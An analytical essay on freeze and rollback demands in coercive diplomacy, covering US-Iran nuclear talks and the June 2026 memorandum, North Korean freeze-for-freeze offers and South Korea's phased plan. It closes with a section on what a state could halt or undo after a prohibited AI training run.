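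The nuclear demands alone went well beyond the 2015 agreement, because Iran would have had to give up its last 5,060 working centrifuges. Pompeo also tied the whole list to one set of sanctions and promised nothing for meeting any single demand. Pauly advises against this arrangement.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In April 2019 Washington announced that it would stop exempting the remaining buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions, and in May Iran said it would abandon the limits in stages. It exceeded both the 300-kilogram and 3.67% limits in July and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

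Twelve demands were probably too many, but Iran had good reason to distrust a new offer of any size, because it had just carried out a large rollback and then lost the reward for it. The timing also suggests that money mattered more than Pompeo's list. Iran's breaches began a year after his speech, when its remaining oil sales were about to collapse.

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. According to Outlook India, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the strikes. That was enough for ten bombs if enriched further, since the agency counts about 42 kilograms at that level per bomb. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and has not said how much of the stock survived or where it is. In March 2026 the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed that a little more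 than 200 kilograms remained in tunnels at Isfahan and that some was also at Natanz.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and the US navy blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated a memorandum of understanding (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it on 17 June.

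The text is in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Its nuclear terms are short:

- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- Until a final deal, Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", while the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region.
- The two governments would agree on a way to deal with the enriched stockpile, with "down blending on-site" (dilution in Iran) under IAEA supervision as the minimum.
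- They would discuss enrichment itself as part of the final deal, which they committed to reach within 60 days unless both agreed to extend.

The 2026 memorandum was a freeze for a freeze, with a rollback still to be negotiated. In 2013 the parties had counted individual cascades and had inspectors on site every day. In 2026 they wrote a single clause on the nuclear status quo, with no numbers, and Iran was keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. It isn't clear what the clause forbade. Iran could have argued that repairing a bombed plant restored the status quo, while Washington could have argued that the repairs changed it.

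According to Outlook India's account of a Reuters report, the draft of 14 June would have required Iran to halt enrichment and not expand its nuclear facilities until a final agreement was reached. Neither requirement appears in the signed text.

The Americans had to act first on several other points. They were to let Iran sell oil and begin lifting the blockade immediately, and to finish lifting it within 30 days. Iran was to arrange safe passage through the strait. Negotiations on a final deal would start only after both governments had begun these steps. They also agreed to plan at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran and to settle a schedule for ending all sanctions. Davenport reports that members of both American parties criticised the memorandum for giving Iran early relief in return for vague nuclear commitments.

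It was also unclear when Iran's frozen funds would become available, and billions of dollars could have depended on a difference in punctuation. In NPR's copy, the United States promises to make the funds available "upon the implementation of this MoU". In Iran Watch's copy, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a full stop comes before that phrase, so the phrase applies only to talks about procedures for releasing the funds.

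In the memorandum, both governments also agreed to refrain from "the threat or use of force", the usual way of enforcing a freeze. Trump still threatened to resume attacks if there was no final deal, which Davenport describes as an apparent violation of the ceasefire.

### How the memorandum collapsed

The truce broke down over shipping about two weeks after the signing. The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* reports that Iran accused the United States of opening a shipping lane outside Iranian control through the strait. Iran struck ships using the lane, and the United States resumed bombing. The United States reimposed the blockade on 14 July and later withdrew its permission for Iranian oil sales.

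A nuclear freeze lost its reward because of a dispute about something else, as had happened in North Korea in 2002. But in North Korea, seals and cameras had shown when the freeze ended. Without inspectors at the bombed sites, nobody outside Iran could tell whether it had kept to the nuclear status quo before or after the collapse.

The 60 days ran out on 17 August. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who said that Iran had not entered into any negotiations. That can be true even though American and Iranian teams met in Lucerne on 21 and 22 June and in Doha a week later, because those meetings were about carrying out the memorandum, and negotiations on a final deal were supposed to come afterwards. Vice President JD Vance claimed good progress on nuclear issues in Lucerne, while Iran said the Americans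 had stated their position without any discussion of details.

By August each side was trying to outlast the other. Boxerman reports in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that Trump had twice considered a major offensive and pulled back. Saudi Arabia and other regional allies had pleaded with him not to attack, and advisers had warned that munitions were running low. Iran could see both of these drawbacks to further coercion. On 8 August it demanded war reparations and an American military withdrawal from the region in exchange for reopening the strait, going beyond the terms it had accepted in June.

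### What Washington asked for next

The American demand on enrichment changed repeatedly in 2026:

- In April the White House called any enrichment in Iran a "red line". By May Trump would accept a suspension of 20 years if Iran gave a real guarantee, according to Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*.
- In June, Davenport writes, Trump suggested that 15 years would do. Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one.
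- In October Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) could not tell whether he was retreating from zero enrichment or describing a first step. The same month, Trump was again calling for zero.
- On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington would allow enrichment to 3.67% in Iran.
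- Later that month Al Arabiya reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment.

The last two items are weak evidence because both rely on unnamed sources at a single channel. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the first report's terms in more detail. Iran would reduce the enrichment of its 60% uranium, perhaps with a third country's help, and admit inspectors, though the parties had not agreed on what the inspectors could do. In return, Washington would release $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen funds and end the blockade, and the strait would reopen. These terms resemble those of 2013 in combining a cap on enrichment, dilution, and a limited payment from Iran's own money.

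Neither government announced such a deal. The Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* relays the second report, which describes talks stalled over the stockpile. Washington may have raised its demand, one source may have been describing a first step and the other a final deal, or the first source may have been wrong.

The governments also disagreed about what to discuss first. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* quotes a senior Iranian official as saying on 5 November that the proposal was open for discussion only after Washington had met seven demands, including lifting sanctions, releasing frozen funds and paying reparations. Washington wanted to discuss nuclear issues in the first round. ANI's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US* reports that Iran's foreign minister,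 Abbas Araghchi, said on 29 November that there was nothing new worth mentioning. Iran was still offering what it called its two-day plan. According to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*, the United States would lift the blockade and sanctions under this plan, and Iran would reopen the strait within 48 hours. Negotiations on a final agreement would follow.

### Halting, diluting and shipping out

Halting enrichment, diluting uranium in Iran and shipping it abroad seem to be increasingly difficult demands, and Iran's answers in 2026 roughly fit that order. Iran was willing to suspend enrichment temporarily. In October its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, did not rule out dilution under international supervision, but said that not even "a particle of enriched uranium" would leave the country. Araghchi repeated on 20 November that this was a red line (The Times of Israel, *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched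 uranium*, 2026).

But in 2015 Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, though it had refused for nine years to stop enriching. It still had a working plant that could replace the material, and most of the uranium it gave up was enriched to below 5%. By late 2026, after the bombing, the 60% stock was probably the most valuable part of the programme it had left, and Iran could not easily make more. So how hard it is for a target to ship material out depends heavily on whether it can still replace it.

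A longer halt is also a larger demand, because each extra year of suspension adds to the progress Iran would forgo (*G* in the model of the target's choice). A permanent ban is still a freeze by definition, but it might be harder for Iran to accept than diluting the whole stock. The bombing may have made a long ban even harder to accept, because Iran now has so much to rebuild.

Dilution is a partial rollback because it undoes enrichment work but removes no uranium-235. If all 440.9 kilograms of the enriched uranium survived, diluting it to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce nearly 9,000 kilograms. The 2015 cap was 300 kilograms of uranium gas, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, so Iran would hold more than 40 times as much as the cap allowed. This helps explain why, by Davenport's account, Trump still seemed to want the diluted material shipped abroad.

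Dilution would still greatly lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough 90% uranium for one bomb, especially if it has no large enrichment plant. A hidden plant with 200 advanced centrifuges, each doing five standard units of enrichment work a year, would take roughly a month using the 60% stock, but one to two years using the diluted stock. With 5,000 such centrifuges, the diluted stock would take only two to four weeks. So the value of dilution depends on Iran halting centrifuge production, and on inspectors being able to verify the halt.

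The war makes it hard to say how much the type of demand mattered in 2026. Iran had reason to think it might be attacked even if it complied, since Israel struck in June 2025 while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating, and fighting resumed soon after the June 2026 memorandum. Araghchi asked in November what the point was of an agreement that might be violated two months later. A smaller nuclear demand would do little to ease that fear. Iran was also coercing the United States by closing the strait, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. That leverage let Iran wait for better terms, which it could not do in 2013, when it had nothing comparable.

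Tehran may also have read Washington's demands for shorter suspensions as weakness. Washington reduced its demand between April and June, as the war became costlier and less popular in the United States, and Iran demanded more in August. That sequence fits the earlier argument that when a demand falls, the target looks for whatever else changed. But Iran also had a new grievance by August, because Washington had resumed bombing and restored the blockade.

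Even if Iran agreed to ship the stock out, inspectors would have difficulty verifying that all of it had left, because they have not been able to check it since June 2025. If Iran handed over 300 kilograms and said the bombing had buried or destroyed the rest, inspectors would have to find or account for the other 140.9 kilograms, enough for about three bombs.

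## Why have freeze-for-freeze offers so often been refused?

In a freeze-for-freeze, each side suspends an activity that the other objects to, as the United States and Iran promised to do in June 2026. This suits governments that distrust each other, because neither has to give up anything for good. For example, if North Korea stopped testing missiles and the United States stopped holding military exercises nearby, either could start again fairly soon after catching the other cheating.

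Governments have nevertheless refused most such offers. The table lists the main offers, along with a 2012 deal in which the United States agreed to provide food in return for a freeze.

| Year and target | What the target would halt | What it would get | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Iran | Adding centrifuges, for six weeks | No new UN sanctions | Iran did not accept |
| 2012, North Korea | Nuclear tests, long-range missile launches, enrichment at Yongbyon | 240,000 tons of food aid | Collapsed within two months |
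| 2015, North Korea | Nuclear tests, temporarily | No US exercises with South Korea that year | The United States refused |
| 2017, North Korea | Nuclear and missile tests | No large US exercises with South Korea | The United States and South Korea refused |
| 2018, North Korea | Nuclear and long-range missile tests | No major US exercises with South Korea | Took effect without a written exchange, and broke down by 2022 |

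### The offers of 2008, 2015 and 2017

In June 2008 the European Union's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, took a freeze-for-freeze offer from the six powers to Tehran. For six weeks Iran would install no new centrifuges and the six would seek no new UN sanctions, while the two sides held preliminary talks. Formal negotiations would begin only if Iran then suspended enrichment altogether, which it had refused to do since 2006. The United States sent a senior diplomat, William Burns, to a meeting in Geneva that July, but Iran did not take up the freeze in its written replies.

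Iran maintained that it had a legal right to enrich uranium and that the UN sanctions were themselves illegal. It also stood to gain very little. A promise not to impose new sanctions is worth only as much as the target's fear of them, so the offer had to pass the same test as a plain threat, *qC* > *G*. If new sanctions would have cost Iran 50, and it saw a 20% chance that Russia and China would let them through the Security Council, the promise was worth 10. The Council's next resolution, that September, added no sanctions, and it did not impose another round until June 2010. Iran therefore went two years without new UN sanctions while it kept adding centrifuges. (The European Union did impose some of its own, on Iran's largest bank, nine days after Solana's visit.)

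The next offer came from a target, North Korea, which said on 9 January 2015 that it would temporarily suspend nuclear tests if the United States suspended its exercises with South Korea that year. The State Department refused the next day. It called the offer an implicit threat and said that routine exercises should not be linked to a test that the Security Council had forbidden.

The terms were also lopsided. The allies held large exercises every year, whereas North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013. Washington would have cancelled exercises that were certain to happen to prevent a test that, judging by that record, had roughly a one in three chance of happening in 2015. The offer also didn't cover missiles or the production of bomb material. The exercises went ahead, and North Korea held no nuclear tests in 2015 but two in 2016. If the two governments could have renewed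 the exchange every year, refusing it may have been a mistake.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a "double suspension" in March 2017, and Russia backed the proposal that July. American and South Korean diplomats turned it down at the United Nations. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, wanted North Korea to first show interest in complying with Security Council resolutions. Her South Korean counterpart said that other governments should not reward provocation with dialogue.

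Ratner, in *Don't Buy China's Peace Plan for North Korea*, gives three basic reasons why the Obama administration had shelved a similar idea. North Korea would never accept the inspections that a freeze required, and the exercises prepared the allies for a real war. The third reason, which Ratner thought mattered most, was timing. The Security Council had just adopted sanctions that could cut North Korea's hard currency by more than $800 million if other states enforced them, and he saw no sense in bargaining just before Washington's position improved.

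Waiting also gave North Korea time to improve its weapons. It launched its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in July 2017 and carried out its sixth and most powerful nuclear test in September. By the time Kim Jong Un opened talks early in 2018, he had missiles that could probably reach the American mainland, and he gave up much less by pausing his tests than he would have in March 2017. A supporter of Ratner's advice could still say that it worked, because sanctions became much tighter during the wait and Kim then opened talks.

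### The rocket launch that ended the 2012 deal

Two governments can agree on a halt and still disagree about what it covers. On 29 February 2012, the United States and North Korea announced a deal in separate statements, without a common text. North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and would let IAEA inspectors return. The United States would send food. Sixteen days later, North Korea said it would launch a satellite for the hundredth anniversary of Kim Il Sung's birth.

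A rocket that carries a satellite uses much the same engines, stages and guidance as a long-range missile. The main difference is that a missile's warhead must survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere, which a satellite launch does not test. North Korea said it was exercising every country's right to explore space. Washington said the launch would break the moratorium, and pointed out that the Security Council had banned North Korea from any launch using ballistic missile technology. American negotiators said they had warned the North Koreans about satellites during the talks, but neither government mentioned satellites in its statement.

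The rocket broke apart soon after take-off on 13 April. Washington had already suspended the food aid, and within days North Korea said it was no longer bound by the deal. The inspectors did not return to Yongbyon. The dispute over a failed rocket had also ended a freeze on enrichment, which probably mattered more to the United States than the rocket. The two governments could easily have written "including satellite launches" into their statements, but North Korea might have refused to agree to that. In that case, the vague wording had only let both governments announce a deal they had not reached.

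A nuclear test is a much clearer trigger. But a missile moratorium always needs a definition, and a narrow one also causes trouble, as the next attempt showed.

### The undeclared exchange of 2018

In April 2018 Kim announced that North Korea would stop testing nuclear weapons and ICBMs, and in May it blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site. President Trump met him in Singapore on 12 June and then said the United States would stop its "war games" with South Korea. The allies cancelled that August's major exercise. This was close to the plan Washington had refused a year before, except that no document linked the two suspensions or specified how long they should last.

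Kim said that he no longer needed the tests because the weapons were complete. That was partly a boast, but it suggests that he had little to lose by stopping, like the target with a nearly finished programme in the model of the target's choice. North Korea had not promised to stop making warhead material, and Secretary of State Pompeo confirmed to the Senate in July 2018 that it was still doing so. Hecker, the scientist who had seen the enrichment plant in 2010, later estimated with colleagues at Stanford that North Korea might have produced enough material in 2018 for up to seven more bombs.

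The exchange ended gradually:

- In February 2019, a summit in Hanoi failed because North Korea wanted extensive sanctions relief for limited steps towards disarmament.
- In May 2019, North Korea resumed short-range missile tests. Trump played them down because they were not long-range, although they could hit South Korea.
- At the end of 2019, Kim said he no longer felt bound by his moratorium. He complained that the allies had held dozens of smaller drills that Trump had personally promised to stop.
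- In March 2022, North Korea launched an ICBM again. That August, the allies brought back large field exercises.

North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since September 2017, according to News' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026).

The halt to ICBM tests thus lasted almost four years, more than two of them after Kim had disowned it. That is a decent record for an unwritten arrangement, but it's hard to say how much the cancelled exercises contributed to it. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 because of COVID-19, and the allies cut some of their drills for the same reason. Kim may also have paused until his engineers had new missiles to test.

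### Is it wrong to trade lawful exercises for illegal tests?

American officials have long objected that a freeze-for-freeze puts a lawful activity on the same footing as an unlawful one. Williams (2017), in *Taking China Seriously on a North Korea Deal*, accepts their description of the military exercises as lawful, defensive and important for readiness, but still thinks they should have considered the Chinese plan. Governments can trade concessions without agreeing that the concessions are morally equal. In 2014, for example, the United States released some of Iran's oil money without conceding that blocking it had been wrong.

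A more practical worry is that a state may break more rules if each breach gives it something to trade. But this applies to every kind of reward, including sanctions relief and fuel oil, so a coercer that takes it seriously has to rely on threats alone. Both coercers and their targets have also made the legal argument. In 2008 Iran thought it was being asked to suspend a lawful activity in return for relief from an unlawful one.

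Cancelling exercises also does military harm that can't be entirely reversed. Commanders rotate out of their posts, so after a year's gap the people running the next exercise may never have done one. The analyst Yang Uk makes this point in the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea shrugs off Trump's scaled-back drills with South Korea* (2026). Williams suggested smaller changes, such as moving some exercises off the peninsula, doing more of the work on computers, and dropping drills that rehearse killing North Korea's leaders.

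Williams also wanted China to contribute to the deal. The allies would offer to shrink their March 2018 exercises if North Korea immediately suspended tests and exports of nuclear technology, and if China then enforced sanctions more strictly for six months. Washington would get more than a pause in testing, and it could check China's performance before changing any exercise. Williams admitted that China might refuse for fear that North Korea would collapse. Another weakness is that North Korea would stop its tests in return for smaller exercises, yet face tighter sanctions.

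### What can outsiders check?

Ratner and Williams disagree about verification mainly because they describe the Chinese plan differently, and both are right about their own versions. Ratner writes that North Korea would have halted its nuclear and missile *programmes*, which nobody could confirm without highly intrusive inspections. Williams writes that it would have suspended nuclear and missile *testing*, which the United States could verify by itself.

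Halting tests has some value. Williams points out that without more flights, North Korea would be less confident that its missiles worked. But he also reports a fear that North Korea would use the pause to advance other parts of the programme, and in 2018 it did keep making bomb material. A test freeze was the easiest kind to check, but it didn't cover the production of this material, which added most directly to the number of weapons.

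Satellites can narrow this gap a little. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that North Korea had continued to expand Yongbyon since September. The following month, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) used satellite images to identify a large new facility under construction beside the main reactor. Outsiders could therefore probably check a promise not to build at known sites. But they could not tell from satellite images how much uranium the centrifuges in an existing building were enriching, and they would miss a plant at an unknown site.

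### President Lee's three stages

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has proposed a freeze that would cover production. In August 2025 he announced a plan to freeze, then reduce, then dismantle North Korea's nuclear programme, as TRT World's *South Korea unveils three-phase plan to push North Korea towards denuclearisation* reported. He now calls the stages "stop, reduction and dismantlement".

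According to The Dong-A Ilbo, Lee explained the plan to Trump at the Group of Seven summit in 2026. In the first stage, North Korea would stop producing nuclear material, export none of it, and stop developing ICBMs that can reach the United States. It would then cut its stockpile. The last stage would include guarantees of its government's stability. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Lee tells AP he wants step-by-step approach*, adds that North Korea would receive political and economic concessions at each stage.

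Lee's main argument is that waiting gives North Korea time to build more weapons. South Korean officials estimate that it has 50 to 60 nuclear weapons and makes enough material for 10 to 20 more each year. At that rate, it could have 100 to 160 in five years. During a test freeze as long as the last one, it could add 40 to 80. RTVI's *Южная Корея предложила пока не требовать от КНДР отказа от ядерного оружия* reports that Lee also fears North Korea will be tempted to sell some weapons once it has enough for its own security.

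In September 2026 he told the *New York Times* that it was worth trading sanctions, which he called "not particularly effective anyway", for a stop to new nuclear weapons and ICBM technology. Hürriyet Daily News also quotes him as saying that demanding denuclearisation now guarantees that nothing will happen.

Sanctions can hurt a state enough that it would make a concession to escape them, yet still fail to make it disarm. In the earlier example, a target that weighed losses double would refuse a rollback even if sanctions set it back 100. Lifting them would more than make up for a freeze, which would set it back only 40, if it trusted the offer. Lee's argument fails only if the sanctions have become so weak that relief is worth less to North Korea than further progress. Trade with China and military aid from Russia may have brought it close to that point. If they reduced the harm from sanctions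 from 100 to 35, relief would no longer make up for even a freeze.

### Does a freeze accept what North Korea has gained?

Lee's critics in South Korea mostly worry about the weapons North Korea would keep. *Freeze not enough* (The Korea Herald, 2026) argues that sanctions relief without disarmament would effectively legitimise the arsenal and reward North Korea for building it illegally. It also argues that the allies would share the risk unfairly, because the United States would be rid of a threat from ICBMs that North Korea has yet to perfect, while South Korea would still face its nuclear weapons and shorter-range missiles. *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (Park, 2026) reports the same concern among South Korean experts.

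Supporters reply that agreeing to a freeze doesn't have to mean recognising North Korea as a nuclear state. Lee still names dismantlement as the final stage, and the 2013 interim deal with Iran did lead to a rollback two years later. Refusing a freeze also leaves North Korea with its past gains and lets it add to them. Critics answer that official wording matters less than what each side has left to bargain with, because North Korea has no reason to go on to the second stage if it gets most of what it wants in the first.

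This is the best argument against the plan Lee described in September. Its strength depends on how much sanctions relief the first stage would bring, which he has not specified in detail. The Dong-A Ilbo reported that he had warned in June that lifting sanctions early could remove one of the few remaining sources of leverage. He could offer part of the relief for the halt and keep the rest for the reductions, in line with Pauly's advice to attach a separate penalty to each demand.

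The Korea Herald also says that sanctions would be difficult to restore if North Korea cheated. Russia and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The 2015 Iran agreement avoided this problem by letting any of the governments other than Iran restore UN sanctions without a veto. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A similar clause for North Korea might formally restore the sanctions but do little to reduce its trade with Russia or China. The United States would be safer suspending its own sanctions, or providing benefits in stages.

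A freeze on production would not need an exact count of existing weapons, and estimates of that count vary widely. Trump said in August 2026 that North Korea had 57, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the number at around 60. That same month, South Korea's defence minister estimated up to 120. The gap between 57 and 120 equals about three to six years of production at the rate South Korean officials give. This uncertainty would become a serious problem in Lee's second stage, because nobody could tell whether North Korea had halved its arsenal or had declared only half of it.

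### The exercise cut of August 2026

On 16 August 2026, hours before an annual 11-day exercise began in South Korea, Trump said he had ordered his defence secretary to "substantially reduce" it. He called the exercise hostile to North Korea, which he said had been "unthreatening and respectful" while he was president. The United States and South Korea then agreed to end it on 21 August instead of 27 August and to shrink some field training. The cancelled week would have covered counteroffensive operations, the part North Korea reportedly dislikes most.

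Trump did not ask for anything in return for the cut, so it was half of a freeze-for-freeze. North Korea may not have been his main concern. In the same post he complained that South Korea had refused to help him against Iran, and Yang, among others, read the cut as pressure on Seoul. South Korean officials learned about it from social media.

Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said on 19 August that the cut to US-South Korean military drills was not worth commenting on. According to Sputnik's *South Korea, US Drills Show Clear Hostility Toward North Korea* (2026), she objected to the drills continuing at all. The scholar Lim Eul-chul had already said in Khaleej Times' *US scales back military drills with South Korea* (2026) that only a complete cancellation would mean anything to North Korea. The Korea Times' *President Lee plans to call for phased denuclearization of N. Korea*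 (2026) reports that North Korea had held three more rounds of weapons launches by late September.

In 2015 North Korea offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States suspended its military exercises with South Korea for a year. By 2026 it wanted much more. Kim said in 2025 that he could return to talks only if Washington stopped demanding denuclearisation as a precondition. By then he had a larger arsenal and Russian support, and Lim thinks the collapse of the Hanoi summit had convinced him that the United States was untrustworthy whoever was president.

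### Events since November 2026

Washington may have considered dropping that precondition. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that American officials discussed a statement to prepare for a summit in November. The statement would have asked only for limits on nuclear and missile tests, without demanding that North Korea dismantle its programme or recognising the country as a nuclear state. The report says that North Korea set conditions the United States could not accept, but does not specify them. An administration official denied any push for a summit, and the White House said that its position on denuclearisation had not changed.

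The reported request was even smaller than Lee's first stage, because North Korea could have met it while producing as much material as before. Trump left Asia on 19 November without meeting Kim. A week later, North Korean state media showed Kim at a nuclear facility, where he called for more weapons, especially tactical ones. Zwirko (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* that Kim also denied wanting other countries' recognition. He may have been posturing, since experts quoted in The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) think he is very unlikely to respond unless Washington moves towards recognising North Korea as a nuclear state. But if he meant it, withholding recognition gives the United States less leverage than the critics of a freeze suppose.

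China has also stopped pressing publicly for denuclearisation, the goal behind its 2017 plan. When Xi Jinping received Kim in Beijing on 1 December 2026, neither mentioned it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China*. Trump had said in May that he and Xi shared that goal. *China must commit to NK denuclearization*, a 2026 Korea Times editorial, urged Beijing to say so itself, noting that Xi was due to meet Trump in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

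## After a prohibited AI model is trained, what can be halted and what can be undone?

A training run leaves behind mostly information. Its main product is a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips and software can run the model. Nuclear programmes, by contrast, leave behind plants and materials that people can count, weigh or destroy.

No binding agreement forbids large training runs, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3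 took. The limit would be 10²³ for a run that modifies a model after its initial training. Any run above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

A party that discovered a forbidden run in progress would have to report it and stop it. If the run had already finished, the other parties would need a way to check that the violator had met their demands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules of this kind. It focuses on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so it leaves out much of what a violator could do with a finished model.

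### What a completed run leaves behind

| What remains | Could the violator give it up? | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the training cluster | Yes, by deleting the file | Yes, for disks they can examine |
| Other copies of the weights | Yes, if it knows where they all are | No, unless special chips confined the weights from the start |
| Models trained on its outputs | Yes | Partly, from the training records of large models |
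| Research findings | No, but it could stop using them | Hardly |
| Staff knowledge | No, but staff could move to other work | Partly, from interviews and employment records |
| The computing cluster | Yes | Yes, by inspection |

The cluster is the nearest equivalent to the reactor at Yongbyon, because inspectors can visit it and make sure it stays off. Under the draft, states would treat even a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction. But the violator doesn't need the whole cluster to use the finished model, since running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so confiscating them achieves little unless the coalition controls the supply of new ones.

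Developers often train one model on text that another has written. A violator could have the forbidden model write a huge amount of text, delete the model, and then train a smaller model on that text within the legal limit. The draft would require developers to show inspectors the code and data for any run above 10²² operations, which gives inspectors some chance of catching this. But they would have to recognise the text, which might look much like a permitted model's output.

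The violator's researchers will also have learned which methods work, and they could write down the main ones in a few pages. Scher and colleagues propose restricting further research of this kind. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could interview these people and track where they work. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. A similar programme would give AI researchers less reason to continue this research, but they would still know how to repeat the training run.

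### Why deleting one copy proves little

Inspectors who know how much enriched uranium a country had can weigh what it ships out and work out how much is missing, though they may never find it. Subtraction doesn't work for a model's weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Perfect records of the training run would show how much computing power the violator used, but not how many copies of the weights it made afterwards.

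The copies are also easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even a government that wanted to comply might not know whether an employee had taken a copy home or a foreign intelligence service had stolen one. A violator could also make deletion impossible by publishing the weights. Scher and colleagues think nobody could stop people from using models that developers released before any agreement, and would try only to prevent large modifications to them.

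Baker and colleagues mention a partial solution. Chips with built-in security features could keep the weights encrypted, so that only other chips of the same kind could read them. If every copy had always been encrypted this way, destroying the keys would make them all useless. But these protections would have to be in place before training began, and a government planning a secret violation would be unlikely to install them.

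A deletion demand could still make the violator stop offering the model to customers and running it in data centres that inspectors visit. Inspectors would confirm most of this by monitoring the data centres, whether or not they had seen any disks erased. Any hidden use would stay hidden only if everyone involved kept quiet. So the part of a deletion demand that outsiders can check is mostly a halt on large-scale use.

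### American orders to delete models

The closest real equivalent to a rollback demand for AI comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency. It used to let companies keep what they had built with unlawfully obtained data. For example, Google and YouTube kept algorithms trained on data they had allegedly gathered in breach of children's privacy rules (Weil, 2021). But in 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from information it had collected without proper notice and consent (Gesser, Rubin and Gressel).

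The fullest example is the 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected data (Mintz 2024). A similar definition in an AI agreement would cover a forbidden model and any models trained on its outputs.

The FTC has since made similar demands of other companies. In 2022 WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete models built with children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). Another order required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, CyberScoop reports. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid also received a deletion order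 in 2023. According to EPIC, the reason for such orders is that a company should not keep profiting from models it created or improved with illegally obtained data.

Mintz says the Everalbum case shows that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. It cites a January 2022 compliance report in which the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion. Such a report is a reasonable basis for trusting a company that answers to American courts. If the company lied, the FTC could seek penalties, a judge could order it to hand over its records, and former employees could testify against it. A government that had secretly broken an AI agreement would face none of this at home, so its own statement would be much less credible.

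Everalbum also had less to lose than such a government would. The order covered models built with improperly obtained photographs, but the company could still train new ones on pictures it had permission to use. This rollback left the company free to resume, much as a state can if it ships out its uranium but keeps its enrichment plant. A government that had to delete a forbidden model could not lawfully train a replacement.

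### What a halt would have to cover

A halt to training could cover three activities, and a violator that stopped only one of them could still make a lot of progress.

The most obvious activity to halt is starting another large run from scratch. The second is further training of the finished model, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The draft counts this and other ways of adjusting weights as training runs. It sets a lower cap on computation for later training than for new runs because a relatively small amount of computation can improve an existing model.

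Even that lower limit is hard to enforce. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. The draft allows people to keep up to 16 such chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without routine monitoring. A violator could therefore retrain its model up to the legal limit in a small, unmonitored room within a few months, then continue past it. The largest models might not fit in the memory of so few chips, but several such rooms could work on different versions of a smaller model.

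The third activity is using the finished model for research. Thousands of copies could write code, run experiments and look for better training methods without any change to the model's weights. A ban that covered only training would permit this. Baker and colleagues define a halt more broadly, as refraining from both further development and large-scale deployment of a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues agree that governments would have to control use as well as training if a finished model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. But their draft concentrates on training, because controls on use would be more invasive.

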